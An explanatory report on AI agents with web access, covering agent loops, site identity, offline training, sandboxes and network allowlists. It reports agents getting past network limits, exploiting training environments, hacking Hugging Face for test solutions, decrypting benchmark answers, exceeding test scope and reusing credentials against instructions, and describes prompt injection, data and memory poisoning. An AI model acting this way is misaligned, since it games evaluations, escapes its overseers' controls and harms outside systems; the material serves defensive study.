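# Giving AI agents internet access: the infrastructure, identity, access control and oversight it requires

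## What changes when an AI system can use the internet on its own

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser. Language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot's answer goes to the person who asked, but an agent with internet access also deals with other people's systems. It can open a shop's website, log in to an account, fill in a form, pay, or write an email. The provider is the company that builds and runs the agent, and the user is the person or organisation it acts for. The site operator runs the website, shop, bank or service that the agent visits, and may not know that the visitor is an agent.

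Traders have run bots for decades, and advertisers buy space through automatic auctions, both with nobody at the keyboard. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI agents differ from these programs because their behavior is harder to predict. The designers of a trading bot fixed its objective and its permitted moves, so somebody could list in advance most of what it might do and most of the ways it might fail. An agent's model works out the steps as it goes, often from a vague instruction, so nobody can write such a list for it.

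Agents of this kind reached a mass public in autumn 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on September 8, presented a personal agent that works on its user's goals without waiting for each instruction. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Six weeks after the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had Muse accounts, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). About a quarter of account holders used it daily, and over 25% had shopped with it, spending more than $200 per purchase on average, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers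 to adoption*.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on September 29 with Dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer, works at all hours, and can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts its user connects. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Those figures show how many people OpenAI can reach, not how many use a dot. The start-up Instinct, SpaceXAI and Microsoft offer rival agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

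### The loop

A browsing agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* divides into five steps. A program sends the task to the model. The model returns one or more actions, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The program carries these out in order, captures the updated screen and sends the image back, and the loop repeats until the model returns no further actions. Google's *Computer Use* describes a version in which the program also sends the current page's address, and the loop can end early because of an error, a safety block or the user's decision to stop.

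A screenshot is one of several ways to present a page to an AI system. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 tools for operating a whole desktop from screenshots, including clicking, typing and zooming in, and recommends a separate browser tool for tasks that stay inside web pages. The browser tool reads and acts on the page directly. Some companies also offer a connector, which lets software connect to them without using a web page. If a shop has no connector, Muse uses its ordinary website, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026).

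The model does not access the web directly in any of these arrangements. It outputs a description of a click, and a separate program performs the click. A provider can therefore put a check between the two that does not depend on the model behaving well. Meta uses a second system called Sentinel for this. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. But the model learns what its last action did only from the next page, which someone else wrote. A stranger's text therefore reaches the model by the same route as the information it was looking for. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in content to make the agent serve the attacker's purposes.

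Suppose a user asks an agent to find and buy a train ticket for under $200 and email the itinerary to a colleague. This is a realistic errand, since RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) names the ticket seller Trainline among Meta's partners. The agent opens a booking site, types in two stations and a date, reads the fares, clicks on one, and goes through seat choice and checkout before it turns to the mailbox. The request doesn't specify whether the $200 includes the booking fee, whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, or who should get the email if two people in the address book have the colleague's first name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from traditional software by this ability to work from an under-specified instruction. The agent has to either guess the missing details or stop to ask.

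An agent can make a mistake on any turn of the loop, so longer tasks are more likely to go wrong. An agent that got 99 turns in 100 right and never noticed its own mistakes would finish a fifty-turn task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605). Real agents catch some of their mistakes, and they are improving fast. On LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks such as putting together a grocery order, GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Even after that improvement in under a year, many tasks still go partly wrong.

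### Reading, transacting and communicating

The harm an agent's mistake can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do with its access. An agent that can only read might get the train times wrong, and the user might then waste an hour or make a decision based on bad information. But the user may catch the mistake before acting on it. Reading becomes riskier when the agent can see private material, such as a mailbox, because it could leak anything it has read if it has some way to send data out.

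Transacting means changing something on another party's system, for example by buying, booking, cancelling, deleting or altering a setting. Unless the agent stops for approval, a mistake takes effect before anyone has looked at it, and the damage depends on whether someone can undo it. Banks can void fraudulent payments, and US law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, as Chan and colleagues point out. Money spent on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day is harder to recover, and deleted data may be gone for good. Axios reported that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted an account of an agent called OpenClaw deleting files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email.

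When an agent sends messages, it involves people who never agreed to deal with one. Sending an itinerary to the wrong colleague does less damage than buying the wrong ticket, but nobody can undo it once the colleague has read the message, which goes out under the user's name. The message may also contain things the user would never have sent. Shortly before Muse's British launch, Reuters reported complaints from Meta's own staff, including one about a message from Muse that listed random bank balances. The Paypers adds that most of the reported faults came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. If the recipient is another agent, the message becomes input to that agent's own loop, and Chan and colleagues cite research on "worms", texts or images that hijack one agent and use it to spread to the next.

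Providers have built some of these distinctions into their products. Muse's users can grant read and write permission separately, and Muse asks before it buys anything or sends an email. A dot doing background research has read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change content in apps or operate the browser, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. The train errand needs all three kinds of access, and a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the next. If the agent misreads a date, it can buy a ticket for the wrong day and send the colleague the wrong itinerary, which the colleague then plans around.

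### What the web assumes about its visitors

Site operators have mostly assumed that a person is behind each session, and the session cookie reflects that assumption. The basic web protocol does not link one request to the next, so when somebody logs in, the site sends the browser a cookie containing a long random string. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request, and the site gives access to the account to whoever presents the string.

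The cookie shows that a login took place, but not who is acting now. When people did their own clicking, this mattered mainly if a thief copied the cookie. Once a user lets an agent into the account, the account holder is routinely not the one acting. In the train errand, the booking site's records would show that a customer logged in, chose a fare and paid. If the ticket turned out to be wrong, no one could tell from those records whether the customer chose badly or the agent misread the page.

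Site operators had two ways of handling visitors with no person behind them. Search engines' crawlers identify themselves with each request, and an operator can admit them or tell them to stay away. Operators try to detect and block the rest by network address, by inhuman speed, or with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of images. Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs as unreliable, and note that network addresses change and that several people may share one. A personal agent fits neither approach well, because it is software acting for a customer who may be about to buy something. Some operators refuse such agents (the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete accounts that use them), while others would like to admit them if they could tell whose they were, for instance from a cryptographic signature on each request.

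According to *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026), a site operator would now need to know which agent is acting and for whom, who authorised it, what it may do, for how long and on what conditions, and whether anyone can check and revoke that permission. A successful login used to establish most of this, because the same person logged in, made the decisions and clicked.

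### Build new systems or extend the old ones?

One response is to train agents better, so that they misread fewer dates and resist more attacks. Chan and colleagues think this is useful but insufficient, just as road safety requires traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as driver training. Training changes only one provider's agent, while a site operator meets agents from many providers, including some that users have modified and some whose users mean harm. The operator cannot inspect how any of them were trained. Even if an agent is well trained, the operator still doesn't know who will be responsible for the damage if a user orders it to break the law.

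They therefore propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with others. It has three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. Interaction covers the channels and rules through which agents deal with websites, people and each other. Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions.

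The other camp holds that logins, bot management and card controls can be extended to agents, and it bases its case more on products than on papers. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot signs in with a password the user has already saved in 1Password and pays through a wallet OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, bases its permissions on OAuth, an existing standard that lets users give one service access to their account at another without sharing the password.

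The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their infrastructure may be "simply extensions of existing systems and protocols". The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of tying users to agents through OpenID, which already handles logins across many websites. The two camps still disagree about how much existing systems can do, and the paper is specific about this.

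| Function | What the paper proposes | What already does part of the job | Where that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Links from agents to legal identities, certificates, IDs for individual agents | Account logins, banks' identity checks, OAuth tokens | Some services know only a pseudonym; a token works at one service and cannot connect an agent with the helper agents it starts |
| Interaction | Separate channels for agents, oversight layers, messaging between agents, devices that enforce commitments | CAPTCHAs, speed checks, account freezes, email | Detection is unreliable; some sign-ups need a human with a phone number |
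| Response | Incident reports, ways to undo an agent's actions | Card disputes, content takedowns, bug bounties | In 2025 nothing obliged governments or companies to act on AI incident reports; some actions have no undo |

Existing systems are easier to adopt than new ones built for agents. An agent ID is useless until site operators recognise it, whereas online shops already take cards. A bad protocol is also hard to replace once it is widely shared. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic, with no check that the information is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide, and networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol. The example is a reason not to rush new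 standards, but it also shows the risk of keeping old ones.

The case for extension may also grow stronger over time. In 2025 agents struggled with web pages made for people. Chan and colleagues saw this as a reason for providers to accept separate channels, but one that could disappear once agents managed ordinary pages. It seems largely to have disappeared. An agent that can shop on the human website has little need for a separate channel unless the site operator requires one or makes it faster.

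The old systems can handle much of the train ticket task. The booking site has a customer account, the card issuer has a procedure for disputed charges, and the colleague's mail program shows which address sent the itinerary. But none of them has a record of the user's instruction. The $200 limit exists only in the user's conversation with the provider's system. Unless the user has also set a limit on the card, a $240 fare will look to the site operator and the card issuer like any other purchase by a known customer. The colleague cannot tell whether the user ever read the email.

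## Letting an AI system learn from the live web

To buy a train ticket, an agent needs general knowledge of how booking sites usually work and information about today's fares. The general knowledge comes from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Changing the weights affects everyone who uses the model. The fares come from pages the agent reads during the task. Reading them doesn't change the weights, and the information is lost when the task ends unless the system saves it.

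A developer can let a model learn from the live web, from a copy of the web stored on the developer's own machines, or from simulated sites built for practice. OpenAI used to let its most advanced models reach the live web during training, but stopped in autumn 2026.

### From saved pages to saved notes

Most of a language model's knowledge of the world comes from collected web pages. A crawler downloads them, the developer filters them, and the model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI states that it does not intentionally collect from behind paywalls or from the dark web, and that it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information. The crawler puts some load on the websites it visits, but the model is trained only on saved text and cannot act on a website at this stage. It also cannot learn about changes made after the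 crawl, such as a new timetable.

Developers use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach a model to operate a booking site, because reading about such sites does not teach it how. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk on OpenAI's infrastructure, describes the cycle for tasks that involve running code. The model works through a task one action at a time, in the same loop as a finished agent. A grader then scores the outcome, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. On a web task, an action might be a search or a click.

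Training reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including shortcuts nobody intended. During one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment when their tools failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A trained model gets current information, such as today's fares, by searching while it answers. That search can use stored pages instead of the live web. Search Engine Roundtable quotes an OpenAI help page on a setting for some ChatGPT workspaces that has the model answer from pages OpenAI has indexed and cached. Such pages are good enough for a question about railway history but little use for checking a fare that changed an hour ago.

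Some systems also keep a memory between sessions, so that an agent can recall, for example, that its user prefers aisle seats. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also counts instruction files, work folders and the saved state of long-running agents as memory, because the agent loads them each time it starts. A memory can go out of date like any stored page, and the user may never look at it.

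### Live, stored or simulated

Suppose a developer wants a model to practice the train errand ten thousand times. On the live site, every successful attempt would buy a seat. Fares would also change between attempts, so it would be hard for the grader to tell whether a lower fare came from a better strategy or a cheaper day. A stored copy shows the same page on every attempt and disturbs nobody, but it cannot take a booking. A simulated site can take a booking, send a confirmation and then reset, but somebody has to build it, and the model may learn habits that work only there. OpenAI now combines cached pages with simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

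The choice looks different for each way of learning:

| Way of learning | Live web | Stored copy | Simulated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on collected pages | Supplies new text, through a crawler | The normal arrangement; repeatable, and open to inspection before use, but ages | Can fill gaps with text written to order, including its author's errors |
| Reinforcement learning on web tasks | Current and realistic; hard to repeat, and mistakes affect real sites | Cheap to repeat; good for search, poor for forms and purchases | Allows purchases and resets; expensive to build, and may not resemble real sites |
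| Search while answering | Needed for prices, news and availability | Safer and quicker for settled facts; may be out of date | Useful for testing only |
| Memory between sessions | Notes can be current, and can come from a hostile page | Same notes on every run; a hostile page may still be in the copy | Lets developers test memory without a real user's data |

The main argument for live access is realism. In a test of hacking ability that began on July 25, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute let agents use the live internet so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving a model from another lab. The instructions had named several systems as out of bounds, so a written limit was not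 enough to keep the models within scope.

Developers have tried giving models read-only access to the live web. In May 2026, OpenAI agents on web-retrieval tasks found that they could still post to a German programming wiki, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes.

Simulated sites are only as safe as their isolation from the real internet. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by the security company Irregular, which had invented a target for the model to attack. The invented name happened to match a real web address, and Irregular had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. The model attacked the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. A model that has practiced on simulations has some reason to assume that an unfamiliar site is also simulated, so an accidental connection to the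 internet is especially dangerous.

### The computers behind the practice

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at once, and each needs a sandbox, a computer isolated from the other attempts. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs millions of sandboxes a day to train agents. Even one million a day means starting about twelve every second.

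Start-up time therefore matters, and Bhardwaj describes two ways to reduce the delay. An operator can keep a pool of sandboxes running, but idle sandboxes waste memory and processor time. The operator can instead save the memory of a prepared machine and load it on demand. Bhardwaj says this can take milliseconds but doesn't specify the hardware. A hybrid serves requests from the pool and refills it from saved memory.

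A crash near the end of a long task would throw away everything the model had produced on expensive chips. Bhardwaj mentions a personal coding run that lasted about three days. To protect this work, the system takes snapshots of the sandbox's disk. Copying the whole disk each time would be slow, so it uses incremental snapshots, which save only the blocks that have changed since the last one. If a disk has three blocks, A, B and C, and the agent changes B, the snapshot stores the new B and shares A and C with the original. To restore the disk on another machine, the system fetches the original and applies the saved changes in order.

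Snapshots also let a model return to an earlier point and try several approaches from there. But they restore only what is inside the sandbox. If an agent cancels a booking on a live website, restoring the snapshot will not bring the booking back. A simulated site can be included in the snapshot, which is a practical reason to use simulation, apart from safety.

The sandbox also has to behave like an ordinary computer, because a fault in it can make a correct solution fail and teach the model the wrong lesson. Tencent uses gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests to the operating system itself instead of passing them to the host machine. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of coding tasks, once under gVisor and once in an ordinary Linux container. In the container, 86.78% of the cases passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first, which is about 1,200 fewer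 cases. After repairs, 86.91% passed under gVisor.

gVisor didn't cause most of the failures. About 13% of cases also failed in the ordinary container, largely because of unreliable tests and badly prepared environments. Without that comparison, the engineers would have blamed the sandbox for every failure. One real gVisor fault made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Every agent's sandbox ran that program, so the bug wasted a lot of computing power at Tencent's scale.

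The engineers chose gVisor partly for cost. It runs inside rented virtual machines, but they say the stronger alternative, a small virtual machine for each agent, needs dedicated physical servers. Bhardwaj still advises starting with the small virtual machines, because engineering can recover lost speed but cannot undo a security breach. Tencent's figures are for coding tasks. Web tasks also need a browser in every sandbox and the stored or simulated sites it visits.

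### Finding the answers online

A model with web access can look up the answers to a test it is taking. Researchers call this contamination, and it used to happen mainly when test questions ended up in the training text. BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, guards against that by publishing its answers in encrypted form. However, the means of decrypting them is also public because testers need it.

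Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, got around this in early 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (ypyl, 2026) reports that the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp without being told, and decrypted the answers. One episode took about 40.5 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), 38 times the median. The rate of such unconventional solutions was 0.24% with a single agent and 0.87% with several working together. Anthropic confirms the behavior and adds that Claude models have also searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

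If those rates include every case, cheating added less than one point to the score, even at the 0.87% rate and even if the model could not have found any of those answers honestly. But a tester has to find the cases before subtracting them, which requires reading what the agent did as well as marking its answer. Cheating in training is worse than cheating in a test, because a successful cheat earns a reward and becomes more likely next time.

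Live web access can also harm outsiders. OpenAI disclosed that its models got online during a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the test's solutions.

A stored copy of the web does not prevent contamination by itself. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run was working with stored pages when its search tool returned irrelevant results. The agent guessed that its question came from the BrowseComp benchmark and was able to download the benchmark's dataset and scoring program from the stored copy, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A developer can at least delete a benchmark's files from a stored copy, which nobody can do for the whole web.

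### Planted pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and a crawler may collect it as training text. An attacker can therefore poison a model by planting text that makes it misbehave when a particular phrase later appears in its input. This would be much harder if the planted text had to make up a fixed share of the training text, which runs to trillions of words.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever its input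 contained the trigger.

The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

An attacker could write 250 pages in an afternoon. Getting them through a developer's filters may be harder, and the experiment did not test that. It also tested only a mild harm, gibberish output, on models of up to 13 billion weights, which are far smaller than today's leading models. Still, the result means developers can't assume that the sheer volume of training data will protect a model, and it gives them a reason to inspect stored text before training on it.

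Poisoning an agent's memory affects fewer people than poisoning training data, but the attacker does not have to wait for the next round of training. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three agents, one for driving, one for answering questions and one for handling health records. Each looked up similar records in a memory or knowledge base before it acted. The researchers added a few malicious records and searched for a trigger phrase that would make the agent retrieve them. With fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

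The experiment assumed that the attacker could write to the memory and get the trigger into a request. The first assumption is unnecessary in some systems. Dong, Xu and colleagues showed in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025) that where several users share an agent's memory, one of them can plant malicious records by sending it ordinary-looking queries. A web page can also plant such records if the agent saves what it reads. Anthropic expects the danger to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, and suggests screening the saved material at the start of each session.

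### OpenAI's pause and the offline rule

The agent in the September 20 run had no answer after searching the BrowseComp files. It then got around OpenAI's network restrictions, gained limited access to the live internet and reached a public chatbot. According to Business Standard, it first asked the chatbot about the capital of France and, once that worked, sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four asked for ways to reach more of the web.

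OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The reward in that run already penalized this kind of behavior, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision.

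OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. This was the second interruption in two months. In August OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and it said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

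During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in the training environment. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost all of the few outside connections OpenAI had kept for metrics, logging and authentication. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI strengthened its defenses and resumed training on October 1.

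On October 23, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it now trains its frontier models offline. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, restates the rule as training "with no live internet access" and explains the reason for it. During training, the company is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies most on restricting and watching what the model can reach. After a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's staff use it for practical work, and the public gets it after a further review. At those stages, safety depends more on the model's own behavior.

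The rule covers training and most evaluation, but some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie. Physically disconnecting the data centers would go further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that this would mean stationing research teams at data centers around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

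OpenAI says its models do not need the live internet for training. That is plausible for searching and for learning how a checkout page works, since most shops change their layout slowly. It is less plausible for rarer problems, such as a seat that sells out between two clicks, because a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought to include. Dots work on the live web with real accounts and cards, so any differences between the simulation and the live web will show up there. OpenAI intends to keep restricting internet access during training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

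## Containing the computer the agent runs on

OpenAI could take its models off the live internet during training, but an agent that has to buy a train ticket needs the booking site. For an agent in use, the provider instead limits the files on its computer, the outside addresses the computer can contact, and what it keeps from one day to the next. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training has made failures less likely. The potential damage grows as users give agents more access, and containment is a way to cap it.

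The basic tool is again the sandbox. In training it is a whole separate computer, but here it can also be a set of limits on what one program may reach. In an example from OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, a program sorting photos may read and change files in the pictures folder but can't upload them, because the sandbox blocks the network. That limit holds whether the agent misread the request, a hostile page misled it or the user asked for something foolish. Sandboxing is much older than AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts it among the established practices that companies can draw on when they deploy agents, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

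### Where the agent runs

An agent can run in the provider's cloud, directly on the user's machine, or in a virtual machine on the user's machine. Running in the cloud keeps the agent away from the user's files, which is a drawback when its task requires them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run commands on the programmer's own computer. OpenAI explains that many developers have laptops set up for their work in ways that would take effort to reproduce elsewhere. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* recommends running the agent on a cloud virtual machine, on a separate computer or at least under a separate user account. Thoughtworks tells readers to assume that someone will break into whichever they choose.

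Wherever the agent runs, something has to separate it from the rest of the machine. Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, send data or start other programs. A container is a group of programs to which the kernel shows only part of the machine. Lecture notes from MIT describe an old Unix mechanism that changes which folder a program treats as the top of the file system, so that the program cannot name any file outside that folder. A program confined this way could still interfere with other running programs. Linux namespaces prevent much of this interference by also limiting which running programs the confined program can name.

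Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and to escape, a program would also have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. According to Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft chose small virtual machines for this reason when it rebuilt Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in companies' cloud systems.

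Microsoft's first design kept everything on one machine, including the harness, which is the program that runs the agent's loop, applies the rules and fetches credentials. During an early test, the agent's login to the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later use. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it was only trying to finish its task. Microsoft now runs the harness separately and confines the model's tools and the code it writes to the virtual machine.

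Anthropic arrived at a similar split for a different reason. Cowork, its agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop, so the whole product stopped working whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine so that Claude could still answer and help with the fault, but kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, though an advantage of the original design was that no program outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception.

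### How much the design asks of the user

Anthropic contains agents differently in each of three products. Claude.ai, the chat service, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine in a sandbox built from the operating system's own controls. Cowork runs in a virtual machine.

| | Temporary container (claude.ai) | Local sandbox (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Cowork) |
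|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Starting a container | Very little delay | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user | None | The user must understand the commands the agent wants to run | None |
| Possible damage | The container on the server | The user's working folder | The folders the user has shared with the virtual machine |

The setup in the middle column suits only programmers. At first, Claude Code let the agent read freely but required the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Its users can usually tell what a command will do, but they soon paid less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added the sandbox, which lets the agent write inside the working folder and blocks the network by default. Prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made fairly safe.

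Cowork uses a virtual machine as a fixed boundary because an office worker can't be expected to judge a line of code that deletes every file of a certain type. The protection still depends partly on the user's judgment, since the user chooses which folders to share. Somebody who shares the whole documents folder to save time gives up much of that protection.

### Which files it sees

Cowork can mount a folder (make it available inside the virtual machine) as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The third mode suits an agent that files expense reports, since it can add new reports without being able to delete old ones. If the agent is allowed to overwrite files, though, it can still destroy their contents. The software also has to check where links (small files that point to another location) lead. If it checks only where the link itself is stored,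 the agent can use a link in a shared folder to reach files outside that folder.

By default, Codex can change files only in the working folder, but it can read most of the files the user can read, because programming tools depend on files scattered across the machine. Some of those files may contain passwords or keys. OpenAI accepts this risk because the default settings also block the network, so a command that reads a key can't send it anywhere. A user who turns on the network to download a software package therefore weakens the protection of every readable file.

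Anthropic tested what can happen without such limits in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, its training and filters had nothing unusual to detect. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request would have prevented this.

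An agent can also cause harm outside its sandbox through the files it changes. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a formatting tool stored in the working folder. If the user's text editor later runs that tool, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three related faults in Claude Code's startup, which let a downloaded project run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

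### Which destinations it may contact

Egress control restricts what may leave the sandbox and where it may go, and is enforced outside the model. It usually relies on a proxy, a program that every outgoing request must pass through. Cloudflare's *Egress control*, a guide for developers who run AI-written code on the company's network, describes how to block all traffic, permit only destinations on a list (an allowlist), add a credential to a request so that the code never sees it, and log requests.

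Microsoft asked its agent to interpret a screenshot, but the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the result. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's instructions forbade it. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data. Under Microsoft's new design, the agent can still try this, but a proxy blocks any destination that the company has not approved.

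Careful computer users wrote rules of this kind by hand long before agents existed. Rutkowska (2011), in *Partitioning my digital life into security domains*, described dividing one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own network rules. The work machine held confidential documents and could contact only the work mail server. Rutkowska browsed the web for work in another machine, which held nothing confidential. The user had to know in advance which machine each task belonged in, and Rutkowska thought most users would want something simpler.

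An allowlist doesn't fully control where data can go, because most destinations do more than one thing. Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work but which also stores files for Anthropic's other customers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the documents through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination means allowing every function that anyone can reach through it.

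Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A second proxy now passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the credential issued to the virtual machine they come from. Microsoft restricts access further for GitHub and similar services. Its proxy supplies a credential for one operation on one named target, and the permission expires after a single use.

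The two companies put these checks in different places. Microsoft's proxy is outside the virtual machine, where the agent can't alter it. Anthropic put its new proxy inside, because requests from Cowork look the same on its servers as any other customer's, and their origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. A proxy there is enough against an agent that has merely followed a bad instruction. It would presumably be less reliable against an agent with full control of the virtual machine, so Anthropic also enforces some limits from outside.

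### The ticket errand, destination by destination

The train errand needs at least five kinds of destination, and each opens more than the errand requires:

| Destination | What the errand needs | What else it opens |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model service | The model's next action | Other functions of the service, such as file storage |
| Search engine and travel sites | Routes and fares | Text from strangers coming in; anything the agent types into a form going out |
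| Booking site, logged in | One ticket | Changing or cancelling other trips, reading saved passengers' details, writing to customer support |
| Payment service | One payment | Further payments, up to whatever limit applies |
| Mail service | One message to one colleague | Reading the mailbox, writing to anyone, attaching any file the agent can see |

The second row is the hardest to control. A coding agent may need only a dozen destinations, which an administrator can list, but an agent comparing fares doesn't know which sites it will need until it has searched. A list long enough to be useful to it would soon include nearly the whole web. Reading also carries risk, because a search or a web form sends out whatever the agent enters. The OpenAI models that posted to a German wiki had been given only a retrieval task. If the user names the booking site at the start, the provider can drop the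 second row.

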